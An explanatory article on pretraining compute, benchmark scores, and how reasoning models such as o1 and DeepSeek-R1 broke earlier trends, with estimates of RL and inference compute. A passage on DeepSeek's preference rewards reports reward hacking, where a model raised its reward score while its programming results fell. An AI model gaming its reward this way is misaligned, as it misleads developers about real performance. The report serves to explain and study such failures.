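# Pretraining compute and benchmark scores after reasoning models

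## What pretraining compute predicted before reasoning models

Pretraining compute is the amount of arithmetic a developer uses to teach a large language model, a type of neural network, to predict text. Until 2024 it was a fair guide to a model's scores on public tests of knowledge, mathematics and science. A developer who used ten times as much could expect a better score and could estimate roughly how much better. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, the first "reasoning model", which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. It scored far above its predecessors on mathematics, coding and science. As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI used little extra training compute to get there, so the old relationship would have predicted almost no change. Explaining the jump requires separating several kinds of compute that older charts could lump together.

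### Terms and the basic estimate

Developers train a language model in two stages, as described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper on a family of openly released models. In pretraining, the developer trains the network to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large collection of text. The resulting base model contains a great deal of information about language and the world, but it does not yet follow instructions or behave like an assistant. Post-training is all the training that comes after, and it uses example answers and human preferences between answers. For reasoning models, it also uses problems with checkable answers through reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens behaviour that led to a reward.

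Inference is running the finished model to answer a question. It also uses compute, roughly in proportion to the number of tokens the model writes. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right.

The unit for all of this is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which means a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Pretraining a leading model of 2024 took more than 10²⁵ of them. Researchers seldom count the operations directly. They use a rule of thumb:

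training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network. For every token, the network runs forward once to make its prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and backward once to work out how each parameter should change, which takes about four. Together these make up the six in the formula. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses the same formula. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, it counts only the active parameters.

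Meta pretrained Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters, and six times the parameter count times the token count is 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches Meta's figure.

Outsiders can do this calculation only where the developer publishes both numbers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, fills some of the gaps by inference. It estimated the compute for Mistral Large by converting a press-reported training cost of less than 20 million euros into rented chip-hours. For GPT-4 it gives 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% interval of 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵, a fivefold range. It gives no figure for GPT-4o, the model that matters most in the comparison with o1. Epoch's tables use the label "training compute" while its text uses "pretraining compute", but hardly anyone needed to distinguish the two for models from 2023 and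 early 2024.

### The benchmarks

Four tests recur in the research on reasoning models, and their formats affect how to read the scores.

GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It is the hardest part of GPQA, a set of 448 questions that specialists wrote so that a web search would not give the answers away. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from other fields got 34% of the full set right, with free use of the web and more than half an hour per question on average. People who held a PhD in the subject, or were working towards one, got 65%. The Diamond subset keeps only the questions that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. Each question has four options, so random guessing yields 25%. Weak models can score even lower, because the usual scoring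 gives no credit for an answer in the wrong format. Epoch AI found that Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% for this reason. In practice the ceiling is around 95%. The best score on the *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard of Vals AI, a model-testing company, was 95.45% in September 2026. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes GPQA as "clearly saturated".

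*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, graded from 1 to 5 for difficulty. Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5* uses the 1,324 test problems graded 5, the hardest level. The model has to produce each answer itself, as a number or an expression, so guessing rarely works. The paper also reports a test of six university students, who each had an hour to solve 20 problems from all five grades without a calculator. A student who does not like mathematics scored lowest, at 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored highest, at 90%, missing problems only through arithmetic slips. The nominal ceiling is therefore 100%. In 2021 the best language model scored 6.9% on the full set.

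The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong high-school students. The Mathematical Association of America runs two versions a year, each with 15 problems. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right about once in a thousand tries. According to Vals AI, the median human entrant has historically solved four to six of the 15 problems. The usual AIME 2024 test set contains all 30 problems from that year's two versions, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025). Each problem is worth more than three percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

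Problems and answers from past AIME papers are public, so a model may have been trained on them. Vals AI calls it suspicious that models did much better on the 2024 problems than on the 2025 ones. The fourth benchmark, Epoch AI's *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025*, avoids some of this problem. It has 45 problems in the same format, which students of an olympiad training programme wrote for practice exams. Epoch AI rates them harder than MATH Level 5. It also warns about contamination of MATH Level 5 in particular, since many developers have tuned their models on mathematical material that may overlap with it.

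Scores from different testers are hard to compare. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch measured 55% over 16 runs and attributed the gap to prompts and settings. That ten-point gap is nearly as large as the gain from a tenfold increase in compute.

### One line through the scores

The simplest way to relate compute to scores is to plot each model's score against the logarithm of its pretraining compute and draw a straight line:

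score = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

The slope b is the number of percentage points a benchmark score gains when compute increases tenfold. Researchers call this relation between compute and score log-linear. If b is 12, then ten times the compute adds 12 points, a hundred times adds 24, and doubling adds 3.6, because log₁₀(2) is about 0.3. The line can fit only the middle of the score range, because scores stay flat near the guessing level until models do better than chance, and flatten again near the ceiling. Over a wide range, an S-shaped curve is a better description.

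Meta built a more careful version to plan Llama 3. Its team pretrained many small models, using between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP, and related compute to the probability that each model gave to the correct answers on a benchmark. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that probability to accuracy, using Meta's older Llama 2 models as well. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the forecast was only slightly below the 96.9% that the 405B model later scored. This was an easy test of the method because the curve is nearly flat at such high scores.

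In 2025 Epoch AI published fits of accuracy against compute for two of the harder benchmarks, using its own test runs and compute estimates. On GPQA Diamond, most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP scored near or below the level of random guessing. Above that point, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5 the slope was about 17 points, with much more scatter. These figures describe the models of that period. The GPQA Diamond slope would not hold among the leading models of 2026, because the benchmark is saturated.

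A few of the models that Epoch tested give a feel for the data.

| Model | Release | Estimated compute (FLOP) | GPQA Diamond | MATH Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 30% | 8% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | February 2024 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 29% | 19% |
| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 35% | 23% |
| Qwen2 72B | June 2024 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 38% | 43% |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 38% | 22% |
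| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 45% | 39% |
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 33% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 51% | 45% |

Within the Llama 3.1 family, the line predicts score gains reasonably well. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with nearly five times the compute of Llama 3.1 70B. With a slope of 12, the predicted gain on GPQA Diamond is about 8 points, and the actual gain was 6. On MATH Level 5, the predicted gain is about 12 points, and the actual gain was 6.

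Pretraining compute predicts scores less well across model families and release dates. Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B have the same compute estimate and came out three months apart, yet the later one scored 17 points higher on MATH Level 5. Qwen2.5 72B, from September 2024, scored 58% with almost the same compute, so the three models' scores span 36 points. GPT-4 shows the effect of age. The trend line would put it about 16 points above DeepSeek-V2 on GPQA Diamond, since DeepSeek-V2, from May 2024, used roughly a twentieth of its compute. But DeepSeek-V2 scored 42%, nine points more than GPT-4. Errors in the compute estimates may explain some of that miss, since the fivefold uncertainty about GPT-4 alone corresponds to almost 9 points on the line, but they cannot explain all of it.

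Epoch pointed out that DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 all outperformed older models trained with the same compute, and it credited algorithmic progress, meaning better data, architectures and training methods. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model but the other two are not, so newer models were already scoring above the trend without reasoning training. Epoch also noted that its trends left out many of the best models of the time because it had no compute estimates for them. One of these was o1, the model that departed most clearly from the trend.

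### What the line predicts for o1

The missing estimate matters less than it might seem, because the prediction needs only the ratio between the two models' compute. In an analysis from 2025, Epoch AI judged that the reasoning models it studied most likely took under 20% more training compute than their non-reasoning counterparts. For o1 the counterpart is GPT-4o, which Epoch calls its "likely predecessor". Taking the full 20%, the GPQA Diamond slope gives

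12 × log₁₀(1.2) ≈ 12 × 0.079 ≈ 1 point

On MATH Level 5, with a slope of 17, the same calculation gives about 1.3 points. Epoch lists a spread of about 2.5 points between repeated runs of GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, so a tester who ran each model once would probably have missed a one-point gain.

The table shows the accuracy scores that OpenAI published at launch in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), with one attempt per question. o1-preview is the early version that OpenAI released to the public that day.

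| Benchmark | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | Gain, GPT-4o to o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% | 26.7 points |
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% | 65.1 points |
| MATH (all levels) | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% | 34.5 points |

(OpenAI's text puts GPT-4o at 12% on the AIME where its table has 9.3%, a difference that changes nothing here.)

On GPQA Diamond, the line predicts a gain of one point, and the measured gain is almost 27. Everything in this comparison is open to some doubt. OpenAI tested its own product and ran o1 at its longest-thinking setting, which uses far more inference compute than a plain answer from GPT-4o. The 20% figure for o1's extra training compute is an outside estimate, because OpenAI disclosed neither model's compute. Even so, the prediction is much too low. If OpenAI had used twice as much training compute on o1 as on GPT-4o, the line would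 predict 3.6 points, and ten times as much would give 12, less than half the measured gain.

Independent tests found a jump of about the same size. Epoch AI ran the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, and both scored 49%. o1-preview, released a month after the August version, scored 70%.

The break is less clear on MATH Level 5. Epoch measured 68% for o1-preview and 81% for the smaller o1-mini, against 47% for GPT-4o in August. But Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is not a reasoning model, had risen from 36% in its February 2024 version to 67% in its September version. Google published no compute figures, so it is unclear whether more pretraining contributed to the rise, though the unchanged name suggests it came mostly from better post-training. Either way, pretraining compute was already a poor predictor of competition mathematics scores when o1 arrived.

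The prediction error for GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2 was about 25 points, roughly as large as the error for o1, but the o1 error has fewer possible explanations. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2 differ in developer, data, architecture and year. GPT-4o and o1 come from one company, a few months apart, and probably share most of their pretraining, so the remaining explanations are post-training and the length of the answers.

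### Two claims that sound alike

The claim that pretraining compute alone stopped being enough to predict scores does not imply that compute stopped mattering, although some readers drew that conclusion when reasoning models arrived. In the straight-line formula, compute stops mattering only if the slope b falls to zero, so that a model with ten times the pretraining compute would do no better than a smaller one given the same treatment afterwards. The jump from GPT-4o to o1 bears on a, the height of the line. If Epoch's judgement is right, the two models have almost the same pretraining compute, so comparing their scores gives no information about the slope.

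The limited evidence on the slope points the other way. In the same 2025 analysis of reasoning models, Epoch AI still called the link between pretraining compute and benchmark scores "empirically robust", and used it to express o1's gain as a multiple of pretraining compute. If GPQA Diamond scores in 2026 did not rise with pretraining compute, that would not be evidence against the link, because models that all score near 95% have almost no room to differ, whatever their compute.

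In its launch post for o1, OpenAI reported that the model's AIME accuracy rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking before the answer, and it plotted accuracy against the compute used for each on a logarithmic scale. A formula whose only input is pretraining compute leaves out both. This omission mattered little before 2024, because developers used little compute for either.

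## How reasoning training works and what it costs in compute

OpenAI has not published how it trained o1. The best public account of reasoning training comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released DeepSeek-R1, a model with scores similar to o1's, in January 2025. DeepSeek described the method in a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature* that September.

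DeepSeek's R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, so its results are the clearest evidence of what reinforcement learning does on its own. R1, the model DeepSeek meant people to use, went through several more training stages that made its answers readable and useful outside mathematics and coding.

### The training loop

Both models start from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb.

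Many developers next use supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. The model still trains on next-token prediction, but the text is now a problem followed by a good solution, so it learns to work step by step. DeepSeek skipped this stage for R1-Zero. Its researchers suspected that human solutions would narrow the range of approaches the model tried, partly because people often leave their checking and second thoughts out of written solutions.

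At each step of the reinforcement learning loop, DeepSeek had the model write 16 answers to each of 32 problems, 512 in all. The model picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the 16 answers to a problem differ, and often some are right and others wrong. The prompt asked only for reasoning between a pair of markers, followed by an answer.

A program then grades the answers. For a mathematics problem, it compares the final answer with the known one and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, it runs the code against tests. Answers in the required format get a further reward of equal weight. Nothing grades the reasoning, so a bad argument that happens to end in the right number gets the full reward.

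The next operation changes the model's parameters. DeepSeek used a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each answer against the other answers to the same problem:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If all 16 answers have the right format and four are correct, the average reward for correctness is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes every token in the correct answers more likely and every token in the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these advantages. If only one of the 16 is correct, its advantage is +3.87, so a correct answer affects the model more when correct answers are rare. To prevent abrupt changes, DeepSeek caps the effect of any single update and adds a penalty for moving too far from a reference copy of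 the model, which it replaces every 400 steps.

Proximal policy optimization, an older method, gets its baseline from a second network trained to predict the reward. This network is usually about as large as the model. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a good deal of memory and compute.

If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the correctness reward. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will produce at least one correct answer in 16 tries only about 15% of the time. With a 15% chance, it will do so about 93% of the time. This is why Epoch AI stressed that reinforcement learning works much better on a base model that is already strong, and it is one way pretraining compute still matters after the switch to reasoning models. DeepSeek's researchers also think that the mathematics and code in the pretraining data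 allowed V3-Base to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones.

DeepSeek repeated the loop for 10,400 steps, generating about 5.3 million answers. Over that time, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also got longer, although the reward did not depend on length. Words such as "wait", "however" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. After step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both the average length and the accuracy jumped.

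### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese within a single chain, and the model did poorly at writing and general conversation. To build R1, DeepSeek collected a few thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions, had human annotators and its V3 chat model rewrite them in a more natural style, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the result. DeepSeek then ran reinforcement learning again, with an added reward for staying in one language.

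DeepSeek used the resulting model to write solutions to a large set of problems and kept only the correct ones. It combined these with ordinary examples of writing, translation and question answering to make a set of about 800,000 samples, then went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on that set. A last round of 1,700 reinforcement learning steps mixed problems whose answers could be checked with general requests.

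Most of these stages did little to raise reasoning scores. R1 reached 79.8% on AIME 2024, two points above R1-Zero, and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, four points below R1-Zero. The AIME score fell to 59.0% after the small first round of fine-tuning, then recovered to 74.0% with more reinforcement learning. The large gains came on tests of instruction-following and user preference. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers therefore accounts for nearly all of the improvement in mathematics and science, while the other stages mostly made R1-Zero usable as a product.

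### Why mathematics and code came first

Grading 5.3 million answers by hand at a minute each would take almost 90,000 hours. A program can do it with little compute, and it grades the same answer the same way every time. All of DeepSeek's reasoning problems can be graded by program: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in competitive programming, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 15,000 logic puzzles and 8,000 software bugs with tests. The company left out mathematical proofs because proofs written in ordinary prose are hard to check automatically.

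Epoch AI argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning works best on tasks that have plenty of relevant material in the pretraining data and whose solutions take few resources to check. Mathematics and programming meet both conditions. Training a robot arm to load a dishwasher meets neither, and each attempt can take minutes, so the model gets very little feedback for the time spent.

Slow checking was already a problem in programming. Checking a bug fix in a large program means running its tests, and DeepSeek found this so slow that it did little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks. DeepSeek said this was why R1 improved only modestly over V3 on those tasks.

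The range of training problems also seems to matter. Microsoft used only mathematics problems for its reinforcement learning on Phi-4, a small model with 14 billion parameters, and the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) links the model's results on a coding benchmark to the absence of coding problems.

For requests without a correct answer, a developer can train a second model to predict which replies people prefer and use its score as the reward. DeepSeek did this for helpfulness and ran into reward hacking, where a model raises its score without improving its answers. In one run the reward kept climbing while the model's results on programming contests fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 steps of R1's training. Guo and colleagues say that scaling up pure reinforcement learning remains an open challenge for tasks that lack a reliable way to grade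 answers.

Later developers have looked for ways to avoid this problem. Mistral trained Ministral 3, a family of small models, with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual reasoning, and then on general requests. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), the company wrote a checklist for each general request and had a language model judge each answer against it. The reward was the share of items that the answer met. Splitting a vague judgement into smaller ones probably makes it harder to game, but the judge is still a model, and the model in DeepSeek's run learned to exploit a model's judgement. Mistral reports that science and mathematics scores held steady or rose during the training on general requests, which suggests that it avoided that failure.

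### Estimating FLOP from tokens

The rule of thumb for pretraining carries over to reinforcement learning. The forward pass now writes the answers and the backward pass works out the update, so the tokens to count are the ones that the model generates itself:

RL FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens generated

The number of tokens is the number of steps, times the problems per step, times the answers per problem, times the average length of an answer. Epoch AI applied this to Microsoft's Phi-4 run, which had 90 steps with 64 problems each and eight answers per problem:

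90 × 64 × 8 × 10,000 ≈ 460 million tokens

6 × 14 billion × 460 million ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

That is less than 0.01% of the compute for pretraining Phi-4. The 10,000 tokens per answer is the weak point, since Epoch read it off the middle of a graph, but even an answer length several times greater would leave the total tiny. (Microsoft gives the name Phi-4-reasoning to the version that had only supervised fine-tuning, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus to the one that also had reinforcement learning. Epoch uses the shorter name for both.)

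The same method gave a much larger figure for DeepSeek. Soon after R1's release, Epoch AI estimated that the R1-Zero run had about 8,000 steps and an average answer length of 4,000 tokens. It assumed eight FLOP per parameter per token, because V3's design makes generating long answers unusually compute-intensive. DeepSeek had not yet said how many answers it generated per step, so Epoch used the numbers from an earlier DeepSeek project, which had 64 answers to each of 1,024 problems, or 65,536 answers per step. The result was about 2 trillion tokens and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly 20% of V3's pretraining compute. Epoch called the number of answers per step the biggest source of uncertainty.

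The true number was 512. With that number, the full 10,400 steps and the same 4,000 tokens, Epoch's formula gives 21 billion tokens and about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, a hundredth of the original estimate. This is probably somewhat low, because answers grew longer late in the run. DeepSeek's software also appears to pass each answer through the network more often than Epoch assumed, which could add about 50%. Both corrections are far too small to account for the hundredfold difference.

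### What the disclosed GPU-hours imply

DeepSeek has also published how long its chips ran, which allows a separate check. It first revealed the cost in the supplement to the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1*, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The revised text of *DeepSeek-R1* lists 101,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour) for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating the fine-tuning data and 41,000 for R1, a total of 147,000. DeepSeek used 512 Nvidia H800 chips, and the R1-Zero run took about 198 hours.

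Converting this time into FLOP requires the chip's top speed and its utilisation, the fraction of that speed that the work achieves:

FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the H800's peak at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for 16-bit arithmetic and 1.5 × 10¹⁵ for less precise 8-bit arithmetic. At the 8-bit peak with no idle time, the R1-Zero run could have performed at most 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch's estimate of 6 × 10²³ FLOP for that run is more than the hardware could have done.

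Real utilisation is far below 100%, especially for reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20% in their main text, but a lower range, centred on a few percent, in their appendix. At 5 to 20% utilisation with 16-bit arithmetic, R1-Zero used between 1.8 × 10²² and 7.2 × 10²² FLOP, which is 8 to 34 times less than Epoch's estimate. The token count above implies utilisation of about 2%, in line with the appendix.

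Such a low figure is plausible. DeepSeek's chips generated answers in rounds of 8,192, enough for 16 training steps. The whole run had 650 rounds of about 18 minutes each. A single answer of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes at 50 tokens per second, the speed at which DeepSeek served R1 to customers. DeepSeek sped up the longest answers with software techniques, but chips may still have been idle for much of each round while those answers finished.

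Converted in the same way, all 147,000 GPU-hours come to between 2.6 × 10²² and 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly 1 to 3% of V3's pretraining compute. The top of the range would be about 5% if DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic throughout. In chip time, which needs no assumption about utilisation, R1 took 5.5% as many GPU-hours as the 2.66 million that Epoch calculated for pretraining V3. At a rental price of $2 each, DeepSeek's GPU-hours cost $294,000, compared with Epoch's earlier guess of about $1 million.

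These figures cover only the training itself. DeepSeek first tried its method on a 30-billion-parameter model, using different chips, and the published total excludes that work and any other experiments.

R1 scored 12 points higher than V3 on GPQA Diamond with 3% more compute. The trend line predicts a gain of less than a fifth of a point for that increase, so it fails to predict R1's gain, as it did o1's.

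The third documented case is Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which Nvidia derived from Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI reports 140,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning on Nvidia's H100, a chip with the same peak speed as the H800. Assuming 30% utilisation, Epoch estimated this at 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 0.4% of the compute used to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B. Denain and Wu's utilisation range of 5 to 20% would give 2.5 × 10²² to 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek and Nvidia used almost the same amount of chip time on reasoning training, although Llama 3.1 405B took more than ten times as much pretraining compute as V3.

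| Model | Reasoning training (FLOP) | Share of pretraining | Source of the reasoning examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, Epoch's early estimate | 6 × 10²³ | about 20% | DeepSeek's own models |
| DeepSeek-R1, from disclosed GPU-hours | 2.6 × 10²² to 1.0 × 10²³ | about 1 to 3% | DeepSeek's own models |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 1.5 × 10²³ | under 1% | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 4 × 10¹⁹ | under 0.01% | OpenAI's o3-mini |

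### Why a small run can produce a strong model

Microsoft used several hundred times less compute for reinforcement learning on Phi-4 than DeepSeek did on R1, even at the bottom of R1's range, and Epoch still described the resulting scores as impressive. Phi-4 did this well largely because Microsoft had fine-tuned it before the reinforcement learning on solutions written by o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model (see the last column of the table). Nvidia did the same with solutions from R1.

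A reasoning model arrives at good solutions through millions of attempts, many of them failures. Another developer can then train a new model to predict the successful ones token by token, without repeating those attempts. DeepSeek's 800,000 samples average about 5,400 tokens. Fine-tuning a model of Phi-4's size on all of them three times takes about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 4% of the lowest estimate for R1 itself. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models this way, including one with 14 billion parameters, and reports that all of them reasoned better than the ordinary chat versions of the same models.

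Phi-4's 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP therefore covers only the final training step for a model that had already learned to reason from o3-mini's solutions. It excludes the compute used to train o3-mini, which OpenAI has not disclosed. Epoch AI suggested that this kind of copying gives companies such as OpenAI a reason to keep their models' reasoning secret.

The same doubt applies to R1, since some people have wondered whether DeepSeek relied on OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that the web pages in V3-Base's pretraining data included many answers written by OpenAI models, though they say they did not add them on purpose. V3-Base's data ends in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1-preview, so those answers almost certainly came from models without reasoning training. They may have made V3-Base better at mathematics, but it could not have learned o1's way of working from them.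 If DeepSeek's account is accurate, R1-Zero did not learn from another reasoning model, so the compute used to train it is the best available measure of how much is needed to develop reasoning from a strong base model.

The $294,000 DeepSeek spent on R1's reasoning training is a poor guide to what OpenAI spent on o1. o1 may be a larger model than R1, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how efficient its training was. OpenAI has indicated that o3, o1's successor, used ten times as much training compute, but has given no absolute figure for either model. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that every developer was still spending little on reasoning training, and that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains. DeepSeek's spending falls between those two amounts.

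## How scores rise when a model writes longer answers

A developer pays for training once, but a finished model uses compute again for every question:

inference FLOP per question ≈ 2 × active parameters × output tokens

Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, compared with 6 in training, because it needs only the forward pass. DeepSeek-R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so each token takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP and a 10,000-token answer takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁴. R1 would have to write about 4.5 billion answers of that length to match the compute used to pretrain V3.

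The formula leaves out attention, the operation that relates each new token to all the earlier ones. The total compute for attention grows with the square of the answer's length, so the formula understates the compute for very long answers. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) gives the full expression but drops the attention term from many of its examples.

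The tokens in the formula are the ones the model actually writes, which can be far fewer than the user allows. The user sets a budget, either as a hard limit on reasoning tokens or, more loosely, as an effort level such as "low" or "high". Ellis-Mohr and colleagues approximate the average number of tokens used as the smaller of the budget and the number the task needs. If a task has five steps that the model must complete in order, and each try at a step takes 25 tokens and succeeds 20% of the time, the model needs five tries per step on average, or 625 tokens in all. It will use about 625 tokens if the budget is 10,000, but if the budget is 250 it will use nearly all of them and usually fail. A graph with the budget on its horizontal axis can therefore plateau simply because the model had already finished.

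### The log-linear rule

Through the middle of the score range, the relation between score and answer length often has the same form as the older one between score and pretraining compute:

score = a + b × log₁₀(output tokens)

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord found that scores rose from about 20% to about 80% with 100 times more inference compute, across quite different models and benchmarks. That is about 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute, or about 9 for each doubling.

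Ord's main example is a chart that OpenAI published with o1 in September 2024. One panel plots o1's accuracy on the AIME, with a single attempt per question, against the compute used to answer. The points lie close to a straight line from roughly 20% to 80%. OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axis, but Ord used a later version of the chart that has them to confirm that the axis covers a factor of about 100. His reading of 80% at the top end may be slightly high. OpenAI's launch table lists o1 at 74.4% on AIME 2024 at its longest-thinking setting, so if the chart uses the same test, the slope is nearer 27 points than 30 for each tenfold increase in compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) cautions against drawing strong conclusions from slopes that outsiders read off so few points.

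Ord's other main example comes from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The ARC Prize foundation, which runs it, plots scores against cost per task and joins each model's points at different effort levels. Ord drew a line with the 30-point slope over the October 2025 chart, and by eye, OpenAI's model families ran roughly parallel to it. Each model has a single price per token, so ten times the cost means about ten times the tokens, and the slope is about the same for either. He found almost the same slope for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another set of AIME problems, but notes that some combinations of model and benchmark level off below 80% or climb more slowly.

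### Why the line is straight, and where it bends

A single question behaves differently. In the five-step task above, the chance of finishing is 3% with a budget of 250 tokens, 58% with 625 and 98% with 1,250, which forms a steep S-curve when the budget is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

Benchmark questions need very different amounts of work. If 30% of them need between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens and another 30% need between 10,000 and 100,000, each tenfold increase in answer length makes the same number of new questions solvable, and the overall score rises in a straight line when length is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues derive a version of this result by treating an answer as a search through a set of skills, with a fixed chance of finding and applying the right one at each step, and averaging over tasks of varying difficulty. Where the difficulties cluster, their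 theory predicts jumps instead of a line. Their simulated curves resemble the AIME results of o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but they picked parameters to look plausible for such models, so the resemblance is weak evidence that real models work this way. The theory also assumes that a model never loses track of earlier progress and never stops early with a wrong answer, but real models do both.

Like the line for pretraining compute, this one must bend near the ends of the scale. At 30 points per tenfold increase, a model that scores 80% would otherwise reach 110% with ten times the tokens. Curves can also flatten well short of 100%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes levelling off as the typical pattern when a model reasons for longer. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, OpenAI reports a score of 53.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its 2026 models, and only 1.7 points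 less for the same model at medium effort.

Scores on factual questions rise the least. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) compares models at several effort levels or token limits. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote over eight times as many reasoning tokens at higher effort, but its accuracy hardly changed on any of the tests. At the usual slope, that many extra tokens would have added 27 points. GPT-5 gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES, a set of questions that each require several facts, when the effort went from low to medium. It gained nothing more at high effort, although it wrote more than twice as much. This is probably because reasoning can't recover a fact that the model did not learn in training. Two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 improved by more than six points on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, when the limit rose from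 256 to 1,024 tokens, but the lower limit had been cutting them off mid-reasoning. A further doubling brought no improvement.

The log-linear rule concerns giving a model a larger token allowance on the same questions, so it can hold even if longer answers are less accurate across questions of different difficulty. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 solved 83.8% of the easiest puzzles in one collection and 5.7% of the hardest. Over the same range, the tested models' average answer lengths grew from roughly 4,000–11,000 tokens to 20,000–61,000. The paper reports a correlation of −0.58 between tokens and accuracy and concludes that more tokens do not imply better performance. This correlation does not refute the rule, because models write more when a puzzle is hard. The results do show that tens of thousands of tokens were not enough for the hardest puzzles.

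*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) comes closer to the right comparison. Its task is to find a particular sequence in a long text. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose clearly as it wrote more, both on the basic task and on harder variants. But it scored well below its basic-task accuracy on the variants at every token budget tested.

### Many attempts at the same question

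A user can also spend tokens on many separate attempts instead of one long answer. If something can reliably recognise a correct answer, such as a set of tests for a computer program, a single success is enough. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

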